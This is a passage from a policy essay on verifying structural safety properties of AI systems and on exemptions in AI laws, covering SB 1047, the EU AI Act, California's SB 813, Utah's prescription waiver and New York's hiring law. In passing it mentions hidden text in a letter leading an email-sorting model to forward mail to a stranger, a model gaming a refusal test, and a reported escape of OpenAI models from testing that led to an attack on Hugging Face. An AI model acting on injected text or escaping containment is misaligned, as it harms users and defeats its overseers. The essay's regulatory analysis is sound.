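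Location is probably the first claim that chips could support. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This method could show that a chip has not left a region, which matters for export controls, but not that it is in a particular locked room.

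Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, and the industry disagrees about whether even this is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a report that the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him the company could verify chip locations. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the reporters. Regulators should expect similar disputes over other hardware checks, because the companies that know most about what is feasible would also have to pay for the checks.

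### How much access an auditor needs

Whoever does the checking, whether a public inspector or one of the private verification organisations that California has considered, can only be as confident as their access allows. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
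| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The system through its ordinary interface, with filters on and off, and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews, and the system without its safeguards | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion |
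| 4, very high | Continuous | Short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and destructive tests of sample chips | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They describe the costs as very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027, but only with large investments.

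A structural claim should be easier to check than one would expect from these figures, because the levels describe confidence in a whole company. An inspector checking whether one machine in one hospital has a network connection doesn't need the developer's training records. With the hospital's permission, they can be nearly certain after a day's work, without the developer's help.

A narrow check can be correct and still mislead, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product in a company's range and treat it as typical, or test a configuration that differs from the one customers use. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. If the developer sold its drafting assistant to 200 hospitals and an inspector visited one, the finding would cover only that hospital. An exemption for all 200 would need a random sample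 of sites, or a design that no hospital could install with a connection.

The inspector also needs a way to cancel an old finding. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. For a structural claim, that list could be short enough to monitor by machine. The bank's certificate for the payment agent might depend on a $50 limit, a fixed list of shops and the absence of any other way to pay. A change to the limit or the shops could suspend the exemption within minutes, since the bank would know about it immediately. The bank would find it harder to notice if the agent gained a way to pay through another bank.

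### Testing without a causal theory

Car regulators crash a new model at about 50 kilometres an hour and conclude that it would also withstand a crash at 40. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because physics provides a causal theory. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash exerts less force. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about how body weight and other traits affect a dose. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, has no comparable theory linking a model's test results to its later behaviour.

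Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", and no safe one does. A model that has only learned to refuse sentences containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it may answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". More test questions would remove this shortcut, but nobody could be sure that the model hadn't found another.

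One proposal would require human oversight for every dangerous use of a deep learning model, however well the model scores on tests, and warning labels for all other uses. The argument for it is that when cars and drugs fail unexpectedly, scientists correct the theory behind them, but deep learning has no theory to correct. People are unpredictable too, but the law can deter them with punishment, which it can't do with models. Hidden tests don't solve the problem, on this view, because developers who keep adjusting models until they pass end up fitting them to the test.

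Tests can be informative even without a causal theory of how a model behaves. A pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample of voters without knowing why people vote as they do, and a regulator could sample a model's real conversations in the same way to estimate how often it gives bad answers. The estimate fails if the users or the model change, or if someone deliberately looks for the rare bad answer.

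*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, proposes a statistical approach. A regulator would set an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs, then estimate the actual failure rate by sampling from that range. The resulting certificate applies only within that range and doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

The number of samples needed also grows quickly as the margin of error shrinks. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula under which an estimate with margin *t* and 99% confidence needs about ln(100)/(2*t*²) samples. A margin of 0.1% requires 2.3 million samples, which is feasible for software. They also discuss a failure rate of one in a billion, borrowed from aviation. A margin that small would require 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, far more than any test programme could run.

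The objection doesn't apply to structural claims when the argument for them doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The prediction that a disconnected machine will not attack a bank rests on a theory of how computers communicate, which is at least as good as the theory behind crash tests. A regulator can follow the rule that engineers used for the blood warmer and assume that the software does the worst thing it can. If the harm is still impossible, the regulator doesn't need a theory of deep learning to verify the claim.

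Many claims that developers would call structural fail this test. An output filter that relies on a second model raises the whole problem again. A software sandbox is an intermediate case. Engineers understand how it should work but can't list all its bugs, and last year's failed attacks are weak evidence about a model that is better at attacking. The objection also applies fully to the doses in the hospital assistant's letters.

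### What a mathematical proof covers

A proof could, in principle, replace testing. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposes "provable contracts" for powerful AI systems. A regulator would write a rule in a formal language that a computer can check. Before each action, the AI would have to supply a mathematical proof that the action obeys the rule, and a small program would carry out the action only if the proof is valid.

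The idea relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. Omohundro mentions a proof checker of only 708 lines, short enough for an expert to read in full. The AI doesn't have to be trusted, because the checker rejects false proofs. McCann's gate works on the same principle but compares requests with a policy instead of checking proofs. Omohundro prefers proof checking to human approval because people are too slow to supervise advanced systems and can be manipulated or bribed.

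Omohundro expected AI to become superhuman at finding proofs. AI has since proved major open problems, so writing the proofs may no longer be the main difficulty. Writing the safety rules remains a major difficulty, and Omohundro concedes that stating them precisely for fields such as engineering and economics will take enormous effort.

Supporters differ in how much they hope to prove. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who developed the idea with Omohundro, wants proof that the laws of physics rule out harms such as launching a nuclear war or designing a pandemic. He argues that guardrails that merely try to prevent harm will not be enough against a superintelligent opponent.

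Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that deduction needs a complete set of fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Dickson adds that even with such rules, software would struggle to get data about the world accurate enough to apply them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses the proposal that companies should prove synthesised DNA safe for humans. He says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" because scientists don't yet know what much of the body's own genetic material does.

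In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion, because he expects far more dangerous opponents and far better mathematical tools within a decade. Better tools would help with the proofs, but they can't supply missing facts about biology.

Even a proof about software is only as reliable as its model of the hardware. Omohundro notes that certain patterns of access to a memory chip can flip bits that the program never touched. A proof that a sandbox is secure may assume that memory keeps whatever the program wrote. If bits flip, the sandbox can fail even though the proof is logically valid. Engineers can add the known patterns to the model and prove that the code avoids them, but they can't do this for effects that nobody has discovered.

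Proof is most useful for small digital parts with exact rules. A developer could plausibly prove that a gate never forwards a message to an address outside a fixed list. The regulator would then need attestation to confirm that the proven gate is the one running, and an inspection to confirm that no cable bypasses it. No such proof could show that a letter from the hospital's assistant will not harm a patient, because it would need a complete account of medicine and of how doctors read letters.

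### How accurate the check must be

No check is perfect, so a regulator has to decide how many mistakes it can afford. Suppose 100 developers apply for an exemption. The numbers here are illustrative:

- 90 of the systems truly have the property.
- The regulator wrongly rejects 10% of those, so 81 developers receive relief they deserve. Each saves $2 million, or $162 million in total.
- Checking costs $200,000 per application, or $20 million in total.
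- The regulator wrongly accepts 5% of the ten systems that lack the property, which is half a system on average.

The scheme gains $142 million before counting harm. It pays if half a wrongly exempted system causes less harm than that, so the break-even harm is $284 million per system. In general, let *q* be the share of applicants that qualify, *r* the rate of false rejection, *a* the rate of false acceptance, *S* the saving, *V* the cost of a check and *H* the net added harm from a wrongly exempted system. Relief pays if

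*q*(1 − *r*)*S* − *V* > (1 − *q*)*aH*.

*H* is an average, so a 1% chance of a $28.4 billion disaster counts as $284 million. A system that had the property on inspection day and lost it a month later also counts as a false acceptance if the regulator doesn't notice. The break-even harm changes greatly with *q* and *a*:

| Share of applicants that qualify | 1% false acceptance | 5% false acceptance | 20% false acceptance |
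|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $15.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $791 million |
| 90% | $1.4 billion | $284 million | $71 million |
| 50% | $140 million | $28 million | $7 million |
| 20% | $20 million | $4 million | $1 million |

When the share of applicants that qualify falls from 90% to 50%, the scheme can tolerate only a tenth as much harm per mistake, even with equally good inspectors, because more unqualified systems get through and fewer developers earn the saving. The regulator doesn't control who applies, and a valuable exemption may attract developers who hope to pass without qualifying.

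False rejections matter much less than false acceptances. If stricter inspectors rejected 30% of good systems but accepted only 2.5% of bad ones, the break-even harm would rise from $284 million to $424 million. A regulator in doubt should usually refuse, because a rejected developer keeps the duties it already had.

If a check costs $1 million, the lower end of the estimate for a level 2 audit, the break-even harm drops to $124 million. Above $1.62 million, checks cost more than relief saves, even if no bad system passes. If full oversight would also have prevented $500,000 of unforeseen harm per system, the real saving is $1.5 million and the break-even harm is $203 million.

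A regulator could measure its false acceptance rate by giving inspectors systems with deliberate flaws, much as airports test their luggage screeners. If inspectors caught 59 flawed systems in a row, the regulator could be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. For a system whose wrongful exemption would cost $10 billion on average, the rate would have to be below about 0.14%, and showing that would require catching some 2,100 flawed systems in a row. A regulator is unlikely to stage that many tests, so for systems that dangerous it would have to rely on a mechanism simple enough to leave little room for error, such as the physical absence of a cable.

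## Exemptions written into AI bills and laws

A regulator that can verify a structural safety property still needs a law that grants lighter regulation for it, and few laws do. California's exclusion for video game chatbots comes close, because it depends on what the chatbot "cannot" discuss. The EU's exemption for open-source models depends on publishing the model rather than containing it. Most other exemptions that legislators have considered depend on how capable the model is, what its developer intends it to do, or whether the developer has followed a procedure.

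### California's limited duty exemption

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. By June it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to meet further requirements before release and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

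A developer could avoid nearly all of this by determining that its model lacked any "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable one of these harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person
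- a threat of comparable severity

The model had to fall short of these abilities by a reasonable margin, and the developer had to allow for what outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning the model or giving it tools. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, describes the exemption's first version, the "positive safety determination", which required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A later version, renamed the limited duty exemption, required "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than practical certainty.

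Any developer of a covered model could claim the exemption, although copies and modified versions of an existing model ("derivative models") had separate rules. It worked as follows:

1. Before training, the developer could claim the exemption if it expected the model to be weaker than one that already had it. The new model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test) and be no more capable overall. The developer could also compare it with a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.
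2. A developer that couldn't make this comparison had to train the model under the full set of protections and then test it. If the tests gave reasonable assurance that the model was safe enough, the developer could claim the exemption at that point.
3. In both cases, the developer explained its claim to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Nobody had to approve it.
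4. If a claim made before training was an honest mistake, the developer had 30 days after training to report it, and had to stop running the model until it met the ordinary duties. A claim that ignored reasonably foreseeable risks gave no protection.

The shortcut for weaker models could have avoided a lot of repeated testing. Suppose thorough tests cost $2 million and ten developers train similar models. If one developer tests its model and the other nine show that theirs are weaker, the industry spends about $2 million instead of $20 million. But all ten exemptions depend on the same tests, so if the tests missed a single ability, all ten could be wrong. The bill also left unclear what would happen to the other nine if a court rejected the first exemption.

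The shortcut could have been hard to use even for a developer whose model really was weaker, because it required lower scores on "all" relevant benchmarks and test scores vary by chance. If a slightly weaker model has a 95% chance of scoring lower on each of 20 independent benchmarks, it has only a 36% chance of scoring lower on all of them (0.95²⁰).

### Why a committee removed it

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, set out amendments removing the exemption. The committee gave three reasons: developers certified themselves, they had to judge a model before it existed, and it made little sense to exempt models that the bill presumed to be risky.

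Self-certification was a weakness. The penalty for perjury would deter deliberate lies, but a developer could sincerely believe in a poor set of tests. The same amendments required third-party audits from 2028, so the committee could have kept the exemption and required an outside auditor to approve each claim.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the timing, calling the rule a "catch-22" because developers needed to train a model to learn whether it was safe, but could not train it until they knew. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered a version of this argument in April. The bill only required developers to determine, before training, whether they could make the claim. The Chamber was right that few developers could vouch for an untrained model, and the committee thought so too, but the bill let the others put the protections in place, train the model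 and test it afterwards.

Training computation is only a rough guide to danger, and the Assembly committee acknowledged that models above 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless". An exemption would have excused such models individually, but the committee preferred to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold for everyone from 2027. That approach is simpler to administer and harder for one company to manipulate, but a developer with an unusually harmless model would have to wait for the threshold to change.

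An AI safety researcher who broadly supported the bill replied that removing the exemption made compliance more expensive without improving safety. Companies well behind the leaders would have to write full safety protocols for models weaker than ones already shown to be harmless. They could still argue that a model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but only within the full process. This reply is convincing if the developers' claims are accurate. If some are false, the full process could catch them, and the public would benefit from the added expense.

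The committee also found a loophole. The bill exempted derivative models from most of its requirements, and it counted an unmodified copy as a derivative model even if the original developer made it. A developer could therefore train a covered model, copy it to another machine and run the copy with few duties. The amendments closed the loophole by making developers responsible for the copies they control.

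The definition of a hazardous capability also created an exemption, because it covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. This was meant to exclude information that anyone could find online. The committee pointed out that it might also exclude a robot that stabbed people, since its maker could have stabbed them just as easily without it. The amendments limited the exclusion to harms from publicly accessible information. Both drafting errors would have let developers avoid duties without making anything safer.

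The legislature passed a later version of the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". Restoring the exemption would not have addressed this objection, because the exemption also ignored deployment. If the hospital's drafting assistant had used a covered model, its developer would have received no credit for leaving out the internet connection.

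### Whether a missing ability is a structural property

A developer could only have supported a claim that its model qualified for SB 1047's exemption with behavioural tests, as with any claim that a model lacks an ability. The exemption resembles a structural one because a model that lacks the knowledge to design a pathogen can't help with one, whatever its user asks.

The bill partly accounted for the limits of these tests by requiring developers to consider added tools, fine-tuning and a margin for error. These requirements made the claim more meaningful but harder to prove, because developers had to predict what skilled outsiders might achieve with methods that didn't exist yet.

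Even if model B scores lower than model A, the conclusion that B is harmless still depends on the tests of A. B might also be weaker on average but stronger at one dangerous task. For instance, a model trained mainly on virology papers might do poorly at law, mathematics and general knowledge but give excellent advice on viruses. SB 1047 tried to address this by requiring lower scores on all relevant benchmarks, but that works only if the benchmarks include the dangerous task.

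An exemption could instead rely on a structural limit, such as a chess program's restriction to legal moves, without any claim about the model's abilities. Few models above SB 1047's threshold would have qualified, since companies rarely spend $100 million on a program with such limited outputs.

### Narrow tasks under the EU's AI Act

The EU's main exemption depends on the task. Article 6(3) lets the provider (the AI Act's term for the developer or seller) of a system in one of the listed high-risk fields treat it as lower-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

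| What the system is meant to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sort incoming documents into categories |
| Improve work that a person has already finished | Polish the wording of a drafted letter |
| Detect departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human review | Flag a teacher whose grades differ from their usual pattern |
| Prepare for an assessment that someone else will make | Translate or index the documents in a case file |

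A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. An employer could therefore use exempt software to find duplicate job applications, but not to rank applicants by their likely performance.

The exemption depends on the system's intended purpose, which may not match a structural limit. For example, two products might both sort letters into five folders. The first can output only a folder's number, so the worst it can do is choose the wrong folder. The second is a general chat model with email access and an instruction to do nothing but sort. Hidden text in a letter could cause it to forward the other letters to a stranger. Both providers could describe the same narrow purpose, although only the first product is unable to do anything else.

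No authority approves the exemption in advance. The provider documents its assessment, registers the system in an EU database and shows the assessment to a national authority on request. An authority that suspects a mistake can evaluate the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk duties. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those duties.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for these self-exempted systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the requirement, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the final deal. The adopted text requires less information in each entry, but providers must still register and document their assessment before selling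 the system. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that the Commission's attempt failed.

Keeping the register was probably a good decision. An entry takes little work compared with the duties a provider avoids, and without it an authority might not hear of an exempt system until somebody complained. The register also lets authorities look for patterns, such as a company that describes all 30 of its recruitment products as "preparatory". An entry doesn't show that a system qualifies for the exemption, so authorities will need staff to check a sample.

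Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are now in force. But the postponed high-risk duties have not started, so nobody knows how often providers will use the exemption or misapply it.

### Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act also has an exemption for large models, similar to the one California rejected. Under Article 52, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵ operations), or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, despite meeting the threshold, because of its "specific characteristics".

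The Commission then decides whether the arguments are strong enough. If it rejects them, the model keeps its status and the extra duties that come with it. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but has to offer new reasons.

This design avoids two of the Assembly committee's complaints about SB 1047. A public authority judges the claim, and a developer whose claim succeeds gets only partial relief, because it still has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, including those on copyright and training data. The Act allows this relief only "exceptionally", so it is also meant to be rare.

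The evidence would probably have the same weakness. A developer might show that its model used a lot of computation inefficiently and performs no better than much smaller ones, but it would have to rely on test scores. Article 52 does let the Commission question them closely before accepting them. A structural argument would be difficult because the rule applies to the model, and the same model can run in a closed hospital network or control an agent with a bank account.

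### Models similar to a safe one

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision that more closely resembles SB 1047's shortcut. A developer that signs the code must normally have independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, but it can skip this for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model.

The reference model has to have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or meet other conditions set by the code. The developer then compares the two:

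1. It checks that the new model doesn't create a materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It runs inexpensive benchmarks and confirms that the new model's scores are no higher, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. It looks for differences in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The developer also needs to know enough about the reference model, and is assumed to under the code if it made both models. Relying on a competitor's closed model would be much harder, because the competitor has little reason to share the necessary details. SB 1047's shortcut didn't state such a requirement, so a company could have compared its model with a rival's while knowing little about the rival's safeguards.

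The third step makes the code's comparison more useful for structural claims than SB 1047's. Suppose a company updates the model behind its payment agent and also raises the bank's limit from $50 to $5,000. The new model scores no higher on fraud tests. Those benchmarks wouldn't reveal the higher limit, but a comparison of tools and safeguards should, and the company would then have to treat the new version as more dangerous.

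Small increases could still add up. If a developer compared each model with the one before it and allowed a one-point increase each time, a model could pass the tenth comparison despite being ten points above the original. Requiring every reference model to have had a full assessment should prevent this, because a model that skipped part of the process couldn't be the reference for the next.

The code also addresses the question SB 1047 left open. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or apply the full process to the models that relied on it. Six months is reasonable for arranging outside tests, but could be too long if the reference model lost its status because somebody had used it in an attack.

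### Tort protection in return for private oversight

Other proposals would reward developers for accepting oversight, regardless of how their systems are designed. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting these developers from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm. He was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a California bill on the subject.

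Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose one and submit to an audit each year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort when other people misused its models. It would lose this protection if its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw the certificate of a developer that broke the rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

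Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. A person who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, although people can sue a power company if its badly maintained lines start a fire. He argues that a general-purpose AI model has so many uses that its developer can't reasonably pay for every crime committed with it. He also distrusts courts to set technical standards, because judges and juries would do so case by case. He adds that lawsuits are an expensive way to help victims, who by his estimate receive roughly half of the money, compared with an estimated 85% under the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

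The comparison with telephones is weaker for a developer that can recognise and refuse a dangerous request. A telephone company also doesn't help write the fraudster's script. But even a careful developer will miss some misuse, and victims may sue it mainly because it has more money than the criminal.

Ball's safe harbour wouldn't cover every AI accident. He thinks if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, OpenAI could and probably should face liability. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped internal testing would therefore seem to fall outside the safe harbour. Developers would still have a financial reason to build strong sandboxes, but the plan doesn't offer them additional relief for doing so.

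The plan's main benefit and main risk both come from competition between private bodies. Ball expects competition to keep costs down and encourage better methods, with separate bodies for fields such as robotics or open-weight models. But developers would choose their own overseer, so a body might attract customers by setting looser requirements. Before the 2008 crisis, sellers of bonds similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and many highly rated bonds turned out to be poor collateral. The power to revoke a licence would help only if the commission noticed falling standards before an accident revealed them.

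### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

Fathom's bill, SB 813, initially offered developers more protection than Ball's plan. Under its March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered harm caused by developers' own carelessness, whereas Ball's plan covers only misuse by others and excludes gross negligence.

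The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee added that the bill would give companies a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that found one might later seem to have caused harm intentionally. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

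The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. This was a much smaller benefit, since a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which summarises the successive versions, shows that by January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either.

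One version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and another for systems that go well beyond its requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to judge AI in every industry. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the standards.

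Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay one to assess its product, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency will also develop procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their findings, have conflicts of interest or fail to follow appropriate standards.

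Developers get no exemption, immunity or presumption in return. Under the law's one provision about lawsuits over harm caused by AI, an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could use a good audit as evidence that it had been careful. Consumer lawyers had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards, so the provision may add very little. It could also hurt a developer whose audit found a problem that it failed to fix.

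The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, worried that the provision would make voluntary audits practically compulsory, because companies might buy them purely to avoid looking careless in court. It asked for a rule that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The enacted text is narrower and only prevents liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard. The association also complained that the law doesn't specify who decides which standards count as "identified".

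Other proposals require outside audits without offering regulatory relief in return. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year by licensed verification organisations. These audits would mainly examine whether a company follows its safety plan and whether the plan is adequate. SB 813 could still help if a later law created relief for structural safety properties, because California would already have a list of approved inspectors.

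### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah has tried a temporary waiver that limits what the AI can do. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that relax state rules for a company while it tests a product. In January 2026, the state announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A licensed clinician ordinarily has to authorise these renewals.

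The agreement allows the system to renew prescriptions only for drugs that a patient already takes. It covers about 190 commonly prescribed drugs and excludes injections and drugs with a high potential for abuse, such as opioid painkillers and stimulants for ADHD. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system handles the class alone but is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a physician. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

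The drug list can be a structural limit if software outside the model enforces it. A patient might persuade the model that they need an opioid, but the software would refuse to send the prescription. The pharmacist provides another check, as the bank does for the payment agent. Handing over uncertain cases is a behavioural limit if the model decides when it is uncertain. The list also cannot establish that a particular patient should keep taking a drug, because the patient's kidneys may have got worse since the last appointment.

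As its main evidence, Doctronic told Utah that its system's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That result is impressive, but matching a physician's plan doesn't guarantee that the system is right, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

The supervised renewals should be more informative, though 250 is a small sample for detecting rare dangers. If physicians found no serious errors among them, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. A system that issued 100,000 renewals in that class could still make more than 1,000 serious errors. Continued review of a random sample would narrow the uncertainty and detect a decline in performance after Doctronic updated the model.

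Utah can end the agreement early or decline to extend it, and patients could then return to their clinicians for renewals. This makes the waiver safer than a permanent exemption. It also gives Doctronic a strong incentive to keep errors low while the state is watching, so a good first year would be weaker evidence of how the system would perform under a permanent law with less supervision.

### The exemptions compared

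Of these schemes, only Utah's waiver ties relief to a definite limit on the system's actions. The others base it on tests of ability, a stated purpose or an audit.

| Scheme | Property that earns relief | Relief | Who verifies it | How the relief ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's limited duty exemption (removed in 2024) | No hazardous capability | Nearly all of the bill's duties fall away | The developer, under penalty of perjury | The developer reports a mistake, or the claim proves unreasonable |
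| AI Act, Article 6(3) | A narrow or preparatory purpose with no significant risk | Most high-risk duties fall away, but registration remains | The provider, with possible checks by a national authority | The authority reclassifies the system and may impose a fine |
| AI Act, Article 52 | Specific characteristics that keep a large model from posing systemic risk | Systemic-risk duties fall away | The European Commission | The Commission designates the model as a systemic risk |
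| EU code of practice | No more dangerous than a suitable reference model | No outside evaluation for that risk | The developer | The reference model loses its status, and six months pass without a replacement |
| Ball's plan | Compliance with a private body's safety standards | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | A licensed private body, every year | The body withdraws the certificate, or the developer is grossly negligent |
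| SB 813 as enacted | An audit under an identified standard | None guaranteed, though a court may consider the audit | An AI auditor, which may be a state-designated organisation | Not applicable |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | A fixed list of drugs and staged review by physicians | The AI can renew prescriptions without a clinician's authorisation | Physicians and the state | The state ends the agreement or lets it expire |

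## How developers could game the exemption, and what limits it

Most of these exemptions let the developer decide, at least at first, whether its own system qualifies. Developers can game them by meeting the wording of a condition while defeating its purpose, sometimes legally and sometimes through fraud. Exemptions for structural safety are too new to have much of a record, so apart from New York's experience with hiring software, the evidence comes from banks, cars and factories.

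### Classifying a system out of scope

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must commission a bias audit every year from an independent auditor, post the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score 45% of the weight and an interview 55% is therefore not covered, but would be if it swapped the weights and kept the same software.

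In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

A missing report doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students didn't find it. It may have paid for an audit and illegally withheld the result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the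 city, so employers sometimes stay out of scope by actually changing how they hire.

New York's state comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city also relied on public complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

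A regulator could require developers to register every exemption they claim, as the EU does when providers classify their own systems as lower-risk. But a register misses companies that consider themselves outside the law, so the regulator also needs the power to investigate without a complaint. New York's department lacked that power, according to *Null Compliance*. The department has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

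Structural wording would leave less room for argument. It is easier to check whether a system "has no route out of the hospital's network" than whether it "substantially assists" a decision. But a developer might still argue that an automatic backup to a cloud service doesn't count as a route.

### Optimising the measured quantity

Basel II, a set of international banking rules that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan. Supervisors had to approve each model first.

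Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the slow pace of these approvals to test whether banks reported honestly. Banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, so a firm that borrowed from two banks might have one loan under the new rules and another still under the old ones. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but the estimate affected how much capital a bank needed only if its loan was under the new rules.

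For the same firm in the same year, default-rate estimates under the new rules were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the rules had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

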